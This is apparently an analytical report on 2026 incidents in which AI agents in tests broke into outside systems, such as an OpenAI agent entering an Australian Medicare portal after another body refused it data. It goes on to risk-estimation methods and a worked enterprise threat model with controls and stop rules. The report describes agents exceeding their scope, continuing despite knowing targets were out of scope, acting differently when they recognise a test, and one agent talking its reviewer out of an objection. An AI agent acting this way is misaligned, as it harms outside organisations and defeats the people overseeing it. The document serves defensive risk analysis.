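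The longest delay with a detailed public record concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a government body refused to give it some non-public data, so it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by a separate agency, Services Australia. It ran commands on the server without an account or password, read internal files and left a small test file. The agent got aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

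Reports differ on whether the breach happened on 18 or 19 June, probably because of the time difference between Australia and the United States. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws.

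Services Australia then responded slowly. It checked the inbox daily, but nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline at 6pm. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

About 89 days passed between the breach and the portal's removal. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to notice the breach and 30 more to tell anyone, and Services Australia took the remaining five and a half. The agency was quick by comparison, but its response would have been far too slow against an intruder that was still active. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have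 been discovered" without the email.

OpenAI says it spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit, because a company that sends half-checked warnings will waste other people's time, and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations. But the portal stayed online with the flaw for the whole month, and anyone else could have exploited it. Kwon has since conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

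Early information can need correcting later. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the contact with three other government bodies as apparently "entirely normal". By October, the premier of New South Wales had said an OpenAI agent got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office, one of those three bodies.

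The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company also monitors tests in real time, which Kwon says allowed it to warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another unauthorised access. That would be much faster than 84 days, although Infobae doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours run from the access or from its discovery.

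### A criminal, a tester or a supplier

A company that finds an AI agent in its network usually can't tell who runs it. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought the agents might use either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. Both guesses were consistent with a criminal attack, but in fact a developer had switched off the safeguards on its own models for a test.

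Technical traces did not settle the question. A network address identifies a machine, but capable intruders often use other people's machines. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's package server, but this was equally consistent with a criminal having broken into OpenAI and working from there. Many of the commands came from the container of a Modal customer who was also a victim.

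The two companies identified the operator by comparing private evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because it knew an attacker had taken them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If OpenAI had waited until it was certain before sharing its finding, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a criminal.

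Suppose the booking firm sees an unfamiliar program using its build supplier's token at three in the morning. The program could belong to someone who stole the token, to a security tester whom a manager hired without telling the night staff, or to the supplier, whose agent has gone beyond its task. In all three cases, the firm should revoke the token and isolate the build machine, because finding out who is responsible could easily take longer than the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face.

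The firm's next step depends on who is behind the intrusion. If it is a criminal, the firm should expect somebody to sell the data or use it for extortion. A tester should be able to prove they have permission, but the firm should check through a contact it already has, because attackers also claim to be testers, as the group behind GTG-1002 did. If the agent belongs to a supplier, the supplier can stop it and hand over its logs, which are probably better than the firm's own. But the supplier would have to admit a fault to a customer, so the firm can't count on it to call promptly.

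The firm also has to decide whom to tell before it knows who did it. Hugging Face went to law enforcement while the attacker was still unknown, which kept a criminal investigation possible. In Australia, the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says that the agent broke no current law, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Marles had said in September that the case raised questions about whether the agent broke the law, and the police have not investigated them.

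### What the Australian review recommended

The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare case and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders can't see how the review divided the blame between OpenAI and the government for the delay.

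Press reports differ on how much has been decided. Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, reports that legislation planned for 2027 will require AI companies to disclose misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. Until a law passes, companies decide whether to notify. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament when they said they would welcome a requirement.

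HeadTopics reports that companies that report a breach in time can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, since an operator may be the only party that knows about the breach. The length of the reporting period and the event that would start it are still unclear. If the period starts when a company discovers a breach, even an immediate report would have removed only about 30 of the 89 days in the Medicare case. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, OpenAI would have needed to be monitoring the agent in June.

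## Estimating the risk when the environment is uncertain

The booking firm's analyst first estimated a one-in-fifty chance that somebody would reach the customer database with a stolen password. AI agents make such estimates harder because the chance of harm also depends on what an agent believes about its surroundings and on network faults that nobody has found yet. Researchers have published several quantitative models of AI cyber risk since late 2025, but these assume that a person intends harm. The risk from agents like those that attacked strangers during tests in 2026 has to be calculated separately, and the result depends heavily on whether faults expose one run at a time or all runs at once.

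### Frequency times loss

The simplest measure of cyber risk is how often an event happens multiplied by what it costs. If losing the database would cost the booking firm $500,000, a one-in-fifty chance each year gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. This is an average over many years, and in any single year the firm loses either nothing or $500,000.

A scenario tree adds the other possible outcomes as branches, each with its own probability and cost. If the chance of an attempt is one in ten and the chance that it succeeds is one in five, the chance of a failed attempt is 8 per cent. If cleaning up after a failed attempt costs $20,000, that branch adds $1,600, for a total of $11,600 a year. A control that halved the success rate would cut the total to $6,800, so on these figures it is worth up to $4,800 a year to the firm.

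Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same arithmetic worldwide. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across attack types. They then apply a multiplier for how people can access the AI model. It is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

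The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues put global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, so the choice of starting figure alone can change the answer thirtyfold. Anterola and colleagues prefer the larger figure because many victims never report a loss, though that figure also includes money spent on defence. They chose illustrative attack volumes and success rates using their own judgement.

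They also acknowledge that their calculation ignores correlation between the stages of an attack, which can matter a lot. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at 90 per cent of stages, and the other half succeed at 10 per cent. Using the average of 50 per cent for each stage gives a success rate of 12.5 per cent for three-stage attacks. The true figure is about 36.5 per cent, because the skilled half complete 73 per cent of their attacks.

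### Where the inputs come from

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success.

One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assume that about 200 of these are organised groups of ten or so people, that 40 per cent of the groups attack firms of this size, that 40 per cent of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups (range 1 to 40). Each makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500),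 so the central estimate is 2,000 attempts a year worldwide. Because each step is published, other experts can identify exactly which ones they disagree with.

Murray and colleagues base one step of their estimate on human working hours. They reckon that six active members of a group, each spending about five days per attempt, could start six attacks a week. They halve this figure because ten people would struggle to manage that many at once. An agent that does the manual work would raise this limit, so a baseline that assumes human labour is a poor guide to how many attempts to expect now.

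To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would imply for each quantity in the risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the procedure, explains that it relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does, because the links between capability and risk are too complex to calculate directly. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. A Monte Carlo simulation draws many random combinations of values from these ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

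The human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. A language model playing five different experts supplied the figures for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human and simulated estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. In two scenarios, the language model's figures implied that AI made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

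The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. This seems right, because its "state of the art" dates from October 2025 and its models leave out new defences, safeguards on AI products and partly successful attacks. The models also account for rare disasters only indirectly, through experts' guesses about averages.

None of the nine scenarios covers an agent that nobody directed at its victim. Comparing risk with and without AI wouldn't help here, because there are no such attackers without AI, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any type of attack that doesn't yet exist.

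### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A risk threshold marks the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cyber thresholds that AI developers had published by January. Most describe what a model can do, without estimating how likely harm is. They give yes-or-no limits, use undefined words such as "meaningful", and often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A few contain numbers. Magic's, for instance, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI draft suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

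Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a better basis for thresholds, and use phishing as an example. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. In the phishing example, the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

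A network with two nodes can illustrate the method. One node is whether AI wrote a phishing email, and the other is whether the employee who receives it clicks on the link. In one experiment, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing emails, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary ones. At those rates, if AI wrote 30 per cent of the phishing emails a firm receives, employees would click on about 25 per cent of them (0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 12%). If the AI share rose to 80 per cent, the click rate would rise to about 46 per cent. The network can also be used to infer who wrote an email from whether an employee clicked. With an AI share of 30 per cent, there is a 66 per cent chance that AI wrote an email that an employee clicked on.

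A full network would combine incident records, academic research, test results and expert opinion. An analyst can weight an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of real observations, then add field data as it arrives. Monte Carlo simulation can also use expert opinion, and Murray and colleagues ran one on a Bayesian network filled largely with expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues therefore contrast the two methods too sharply when they say that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data. In practice the methods work together, and both depend on the quality of the expert estimates.

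The paper gives no estimate of the actual risk. Its phishing network is a sketch, and Jackson and colleagues admit that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. They also point out that security companies may overstate threats to sell products, that someone has to keep the network up to date, and that there is no dataset to check it against. They suggest testing a network by asking whether it would have predicted campaigns such as GTG-1002. Even with a well-tested network, they say, society would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

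They worried that developers focused too much on unlikely events, such as the complete compromise of a fully patched network. Such a compromise looks less unlikely now that two models have beaten AISI's hardened range, but their broader point still holds because most reported attacks use familiar weaknesses.

### Two rates that differ by a factor of 1,900

Because there is no suitable model for undirected agents, an analyst might estimate the risk from the incident counts. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate.

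Both counts can be correct because they measure different things.

| | Anthropic's review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as an event | A break-in at a real organisation | An unsanctioned action against a real person or organisation |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs that failed, whose prompts denied it | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Most commercial ones missing | Developers' filters against cyber misuse disabled |
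| Task in the runs that failed | Capture-the-flag exercises | Two cyber ranges, with a faulty prompt in some runs |
| How the tester chose the runs | A search of past records | One set of tests over a few days |

This is the reference-class problem. A rate depends on which past cases the analyst groups together, and no group quite matches the case being estimated. An agent that repairs the booking firm's build has safeguards and an innocent task, so neither group fits it.

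Even within AISI's test, the overall rate depends on which models were run and how often. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent, while the other five models did not misbehave in any of their combined 44 runs. More runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised the overall rate without any change in how the models behaved. The 44 runs without misbehaviour are also weak evidence of safety, because a true rate of almost 7 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

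In four of Anthropic's six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Once the name and the open network were in place, each repeat of the exercise could produce the same mistake. The four runs are therefore more like one fault that occurred four times than four independent events.

Anthropic's first review can be counted as six runs or as three incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 1 in 47,000. If incidents occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. Treating the six runs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow range, from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. Both ranges use the number of runs as the denominator, which isn't really right because the number of differently configured exercises matters more. The early Opus 4.6 run that Anthropic found later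 can't simply raise the count to seven, because it came from transcripts that the first search had missed.

The Hugging Face attack shows the same problem on a larger scale. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the roughly 700 that took part were 3.5 per cent of them. But a firm with 1,000 isolated agents shouldn't expect 35 of them to attack somebody, because the 700 shared a server, a message board and one another's discoveries.

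### A formula with the ambiguity in it

Instead of borrowing a rate, a firm can break its own into parts:

expected events a year = runs × chance of an unintended route × chance the agent finds it × chance it treats the target as in scope × chance the controls fail

Each chance is conditional on the ones before it. For example, the last is the chance that the remaining controls fail once an agent has found a route and decided to use it.

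As an invented example, suppose a firm runs AI agents 10,000 times a year. One per cent of runs have an unintended route to outside systems, and the agent finds it in 20 per cent of those. The agent treats what it finds as in scope in half of those cases, and the controls fail in 10 per cent of the cases that remain. The expected number of events is 10,000 × 1% × 20% × 50% × 10% = 1 a year.

The 50 per cent figure needs the most care to estimate. It has to include agents that know they are out of scope and carry on, as many did in July. Suppose 60 per cent of agents believe the target is in scope, and 80 per cent of those go ahead. Of the 40 per cent that know it isn't, 5 per cent go ahead anyway. The total is 48 + 2 = 50 per cent. If clearer instructions cut the share of mistaken agents from 60 to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 20 per cent and the firm would expect 0.4 events a year.

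That improvement depends on the agent's beliefs affecting what it does. In one of Anthropic's replays, signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say it was real but no less likely to continue. For such an agent, clearer information about the target would hardly change the estimate, so the firm would have to reduce the number of routes or strengthen the controls to lower it.

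### When one fault exposes every run

The invented firm's 1 per cent could mean that one run in a hundred has its own separate fault, or that all runs share one configuration, which is wrong in one year out of a hundred. The formula gives the same average in both cases.

If the faults are separate, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an event. The chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. If the fault is shared, there are no events in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, all 10,000 runs have a route, and the expected number of events is 10,000 × 20% × 50% × 10% = 100.

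Runs can also share controls. If one filter protects every run and fails completely in 10 per cent of bad years, disasters are rarer but ten times larger than if it let through 10 per cent of attacks in every bad year.

| What the runs share | Average events a year | Chance of any event in a year | Events in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| The route | 1 | 1% | About 100 |
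| The route and the controls | 1 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

The shared fault is closer to what happened in 2026, when a single misunderstanding left internet access open for months in tests of several developers' models. In nearly all of those test runs, nobody noticed a problem.

A firm therefore can't learn much about a shared fault from a clean record. For a firm with an average of one event a year, the chance of going ten years without an event is about 1 in 22,000 if its faults are separate and 90 per cent if they are shared. If the average really is one, a few years without an event should make the firm suspect that its exposure is shared, because separate faults would probably have caused an event by then. The firm may also have overestimated the average, and the clean record can't show which explanation is right.

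### Budgets, insurance and stress tests

Suppose each event costs the invented firm $50,000. With separate faults, a reserve of $200,000 pays for up to four events and is enough in 99.6 per cent of years. With a shared fault, the same reserve is enough in 99 per cent of years, but in the bad year the firm owes $5 million and is $4.8 million short. A firm that plans only for "99 per cent of years" would therefore be unprepared for its largest loss.

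Insurance suits this sort of loss if the policy counts linked events as one. With a $50,000 excess for each event, the firm recovers nothing if the policy counts the 100 events separately, but up to $4.95 million, subject to the policy's limit, if it counts them as one. The firm should check which applies before it signs.

The insurer faces the same problem across the firms it covers. If it covers 1,000 such firms whose faults are unrelated, about ten have a bad year in any given year, and it pays out around $50 million annually, usually between $20 million and $85 million. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier and the fault lies there, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. Thapa and colleagues describe how shared models, data sources, cloud providers and update channels can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault. An insurer would therefore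 want to know which suppliers its customers share, as well as how good each customer's security is.

Average losses are also hard to compare with legal thresholds for single disasters. California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues note that California's test applies to a single incident, whereas their baseline is an annual total. An average loss of $20 million a year is far below $1 billion, but it could come from one $2 billion incident per century, which would exceed the threshold.

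The firm can run a stress test without estimating how likely the fault is. It assumes that every run has had an open route since January and checks whether it could stop all the runs, work out what they reached, replace the credentials and warn 100 outside organisations. At two working days per victim, the warnings and follow-up alone would take 200 days of staff time. A figure of 100 is plausible because OpenAI has already had to notify more organisations than that.

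The test may lead the firm to split its runs among ten separately built environments. If each has its own 1 per cent chance of a fault, the average is still one event a year. The chance of any event rises to almost 10 per cent, but a year with any events would typically have ten instead of 100. Most firms would probably accept the higher chance, since ten events are easier to survive.

Fast detection also helps more when the fault is shared. If 100 events are spread evenly over the bad year, one occurs every three or four days. A firm that notices the first and halts all its runs within 30 days would have about nine events instead of 100, and its long-run average would fall from 1 to about 0.09. When the faults are separate, fixing the route behind one event doesn't prevent the others. Stopping early also helps only if the runs are spread out, because a firm that launches all 10,000 in a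 weekend might have most of its events before anybody reads the first alert.

### How tests mislead in both directions

Most of the inputs have to come from tests, which can overstate or understate the risk. Tests with safeguards disabled and no defenders overstate it for a well-defended firm that uses a commercial product, though less so for a firm with no night staff that faces an open-weight model. Jackson and colleagues point out that evaluations usually establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, and can miss what determined attackers achieve by combining the model with their own tools.

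An analyst can also count a safeguard twice. If the analyst measures how often agents go ahead with OpenAI's production setup switched on, the "in scope" figure already includes the setup's reported hundredfold benefit. Applying that benefit again to the chance that controls fail could make the risk look 100 times too small.

Models that suspect a test are harder to correct for, because the direction of the error is unknown. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests. If it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be real, the tester sees a rate of 8.2 per cent, while the rate in real use is 1 per cent. If the two rates are swapped, the tester sees 2.8 per cent, while the rate in real use is 10 per cent. The tester can't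 tell from the measured rate alone which kind of model they have.

Anthropic's newer models did severe harm only when they had correctly recognised a simulation. They might behave well in reality, but one that mistook the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, might do harm there too. The firm therefore needs to know both how the model behaves when it believes its environment is real and how often it misjudges whether it is.

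### Ranges and sensitivity

Every input is uncertain, so the firm should give each one a range. The table gives these ranges for the invented firm, with 10,000 runs a year and separate faults.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected events if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unintended route | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chance the agent finds it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 to 2 |
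| Chance it treats the target as in scope | 33% | 50% | 75% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Chance the controls fail | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.2 to 5 |

The firm's estimate is 0.007 events a year with every input at its low value and 150 with every input at its high value. Neither extreme is likely, because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated, and each guess is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. The combined 90 per cent range is then about 0.05 to 19 events a year.

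The average of that combined range is almost five events, although multiplying the central values gives only one. This is because an input ten times higher than expected adds nine events to the estimate, while one ten times lower removes only 0.9. The human experts' ransomware estimates were skewed in the same way, with an average above the middle half of the distribution. A firm that budgets for the product of its best guesses will therefore tend to budget too little.

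The last column of the table is a simple sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the answer depends on each input. Here the firm would learn most from checking for unintended routes, which also takes fairly little effort. If it checks 300 separately built environments and finds no open route, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such environments have one. But if all 300 are copies of one configuration, it has in effect checked only one. Sensitivity analysis won't always single out one input. In the models that Murray and colleagues built, all four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

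### When to estimate again

Some changes should prompt a new estimate straight away:

- The firm adopts a new model, or gives an existing one more time, tools or credentials.
- Somebody changes the network, a package server or a supplier that many runs share.
- A supplier or another customer of that supplier reports an agent outside its scope.
- The firm finds an unintended route, even if no agent used it.
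- The number of runs doubles, or many more of them run at once.

The firm can then combine new evidence with its old estimate, using the weighting method that Jackson and colleagues describe. Suppose an expert estimates that 1 per cent of environments have an open route, and this estimate deserves as much weight as finding open routes in two of 200 environments. The firm then checks 100 separately built environments and finds open routes in four. The new estimate is 6 out of 300, or 2 per cent, which doubles the expected number of events.

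An actual event is the most urgent trigger, because it may be the first sign of a shared fault. Suppose the firm expects a shared fault in 1 per cent of years, with each fault causing about 100 events, and in other years expects isolated events at a rate of one every ten years. After one event, the chance of a shared fault that year rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. It rises to about 68 per cent after a second event in the same year, and to over 98 per cent after a third.

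A 10 per cent chance of roughly 100 events means that the firm should expect about ten more on average if it does nothing. It should therefore pause all the runs after the first event and check what they share, unless pausing them would do more harm than ten events.

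## A revised threat model for an enterprise, worked through

An analyst revising the booking firm's threat model for AI agents can keep the basic method. But the old assumptions about the attacker no longer hold, and replacing them changes most of the model's contents.

### Assumptions to replace

The first outdated assumption on OpenAI's list is that a human continuously directs the attack. An agent can keep running all weekend after its operator has gone home, and the operator may never have wanted an attack. The analyst should therefore ask what an agent could do from a given position before asking who would want to do it.

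The next assumption to revise is that attacks progress linearly. Agents can share what they learn from a refusal, so even a blocked attempt warrants an alert.

The third is the limit of human attention. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that agents make it practical to examine even an obscure firm's old interfaces, forgotten subdomains and code history. He recommends "defensive minimalism", keeping a port, plugin or stored credential only if somebody can justify it.

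The events of 2026 undermine four more assumptions.

| Assumption to drop | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Somebody directs each step | A run continues until something stops it, and perhaps nobody meant it to attack |
| An attack goes phase by phase | Agents try many routes at once and share discoveries |
| Attackers have little attention to spare | An agent may examine every exposed system |
| The attacker wants what the firm owns | An agent may only need a machine, a credential or a route |
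| Insiders are people | An agent with a valid token is an insider, and anyone whose text it reads can try to steer it |
| Internal services sit safely inside the boundary | Any service that fetches, stores or runs things for an agent is a boundary |
| Each flaw has its own severity | A flaw is as serious as the attack path it completes |

Koch calls the property in the bottom row chainability and illustrates it with Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from 2026. Attackers can't exploit the flaw remotely, but anyone who can already run code on a machine can use it to take full control. A firm that runs untrusted code in its build service should patch such a flaw sooner than its severity score alone suggests.

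The analyst can also assume that attackers' agent frameworks currently give up stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security, so bursts of activity and tripped alarms can reveal them. This may not last, so the analyst should record the assumption with a review date.

### The firm and what its agent can reach

Suppose the booking firm has grown to 180 people, including 40 developers and two security staff who work office hours. Its coding agent takes a ticket, changes the code, runs the tests and installs the result. This requires access to the code repository, a package mirror (an internal package server), the ticket system and a cloud deployment role (a set of permissions for installing new versions).

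All four threat sources apply. An attacker's agents might look for a leaked developer token, and a customer might plant instructions in a ticket to take over the firm's own agent. That agent might also exceed its scope when a task is blocked.

An undirected agent from outside could be a customer's assistant. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. This is one case from press reports, but a company that sells booking software is probably more likely to meet such an agent than to meet an escaped research model.

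The analyst next lists what the coding agent can reach.

| Direct access | What the agent can do there | What it can reach from there |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Change code | The build service, which runs the code, and any credentials the build holds |
| Package mirror | Install packages | The internet, and every machine that installs from the same cache |
| Ticket system | Read tickets and reply | Customers, and support staff who can look up customer records |
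| Cloud deployment role | Install a new version | Everything the installed application can read |

Whoever holds the deployment role can read the customer database through the application, because they choose what code it runs and it has to read the database to work. The firm may have missed this because it denied the role direct access to the database and assumed that was enough.

To find complete paths, the analyst draws an arrow from one item to another wherever control of the first lets someone act on the second. Four routes then lead from the agent to the database:

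- Deployment role → live application → database
- Repository → build service → live application → database
- Package mirror → build service → live application → database
- Ticket system → support staff → database

Three of the routes pass through the live application, so one barrier in front of live deployments blocks all three. It doesn't block the route through support staff, who might export records if a request in a ticket seemed to come from a colleague. The firm should label the agent's messages and require staff to confirm such requests through another channel. A cloud credential left in a build script would add a route that bypasses both barriers.

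### Scope and stop conditions

Britain's NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC asks organisations to document what is in and out of scope, set "red lines", and tell the agent when to stop and seek approval. The booking firm could write what is in scope in one sentence: the agent may edit a separate branch of the repository named in its ticket, install approved packages, run tests and deploy to the test account.

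The firm should pair each forbidden action with something that still works if the agent ignores the rule.

| The agent must not | If it tries anyway |
|---|---|
| Use a credential that its run did not receive | Build scripts contain none, and a decoy credential raises an alarm |
| Deploy to the live account | Its role works only in the test account |
| Change its permissions, the build settings or the logs | Only an administrator's separate login can change them |
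| Contact anyone outside the firm | Messages wait until a person sends them |
| Follow instructions it finds in tickets, packages or web pages | Nothing blocks this reliably, so the other limits have to contain the damage |

Unclear cases need their own rules. The agent should stop and ask if:

- it can't tell whether a system is in scope or holds live data
- a system refuses it access, or the task needs something the run did not receive
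- the task seems impossible as written
- a ticket, a file or another agent asks for something beyond the task
- nobody could undo the next step.

The developers must accept a well-explained stop as a proper result, or the agent will have no safe way out of a broken task.

These conditions partly depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty, which the agents in the 2026 incidents often failed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, therefore leaves designers or operators to decide when an agent needs approval. Some stop conditions don't need the agent's judgement. For example, software outside the model can count refusals and pause the run after the second.

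The NCSC also warns that an agent can lose important constraints during a long task when its software condenses earlier text to save space. The firm should repeat the scope whenever this happens.

### Two paths to the customer database

An outsider might start with a developer's leaked token. The NCSC says agent frameworks mostly exploit leaked or default credentials, weak interfaces and configuration mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The firm's own agent starts with a ticket to repair a failed release that needs a private package.

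| Stage | Attacker's agent | The firm's agent on a blocked ticket | Control | What the control relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Uses a leaked token to read the repository | Finds that its token can't open the package | Tokens that expire within an hour | The login service |
| New access | Finds a cloud credential in a build script | Finds the same credential | No stored credentials, and a decoy that raises an alarm | A separate alarm service |
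| Running code | Submits a change that the build service runs | Rewrites the build to use the credential | Unapproved builds run in a virtual machine without live access | The build service |
| Live system | Installs an altered application | Installs its repair to see whether it works | A person approves with a hardware key | The live cloud account |
| Harm | Copies the database | Reads customer records to check the repair | A limit on bulk reads | The database |

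The paths share most of their stages, so the firm can use the same controls for both. Detection differs more, because an attacker's agent will probably be noisy, whereas the firm's own agent uses its usual machine and token during working hours. A person or a monitoring tool has to compare that agent's actions with its ticket to notice that it has gone beyond its task.

The right-hand column shows whether the controls are independent. If the login service also verified the hardware keys, an intruder who controlled that service could defeat the controls at both the "start" and "live system" stages. The firm should therefore register the keys directly with the cloud provider. But the same two people configure all five controls, so they could make the same mistake in each. An outside tester could catch some of these mistakes, and Switzerland's cyber agency recommends regular penetration tests.

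The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy. The booking firm can add one, but shouldn't count it as an independent control if both agents run on the same model. In Irregular's experiments, one agent persuaded its reviewer to drop an objection.

### Who may stop a run

Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision "to take a production system offline can still take an hour". The booking firm can make most of that decision in advance. Any employee may halt an agent run without asking. The on-call developer may also disable the build service and revoke tokens, and may take the live application offline for up to an hour. The head of engineering and the security lead must both agree to a restart.

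Suppose an hour offline costs $2,000 and losing the database costs $500,000. If the shutdown would prevent the loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.4 per cent (2,000/500,000). If the shutdown would work only half the time, the threshold is 0.8 per cent. The developer could shut down the application for 100 false alarms and one real one and still save the firm money.

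Stopping the agent's program may not be enough. The NCSC advises organisations to be able to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the model as well. The firm also needs a list of every credential the agent holds and where to revoke it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes a leak of users' keys from the coding service OpenCode, summarising an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, at the request of an account holder who might not know about the leak. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

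The firm has no night staff, so it should follow the NCSC's suggestion and run the agent only in office hours at first. At nine hours each weekday, the agent would run for 45 of the week's 168 hours, but the firm would lose less work than that implies because developers have to review the results anyway. Attackers will also work outside office hours, so the firm should set up its systems to automatically revoke any token that touches a decoy.

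### Tests and review dates

If the firm launches the agent in January 2027, it could set these tests:

- Before launch and after each change of model, give the agent 60 blocked tickets with a decoy credential within reach. It passes if it never uses the decoy.
- Every month, try to reach the internet and the live account through each service the agent can use.
- Every quarter, starting in April, raise an unannounced alarm at night and time how long staff take to revoke every token. The target is 15 minutes.
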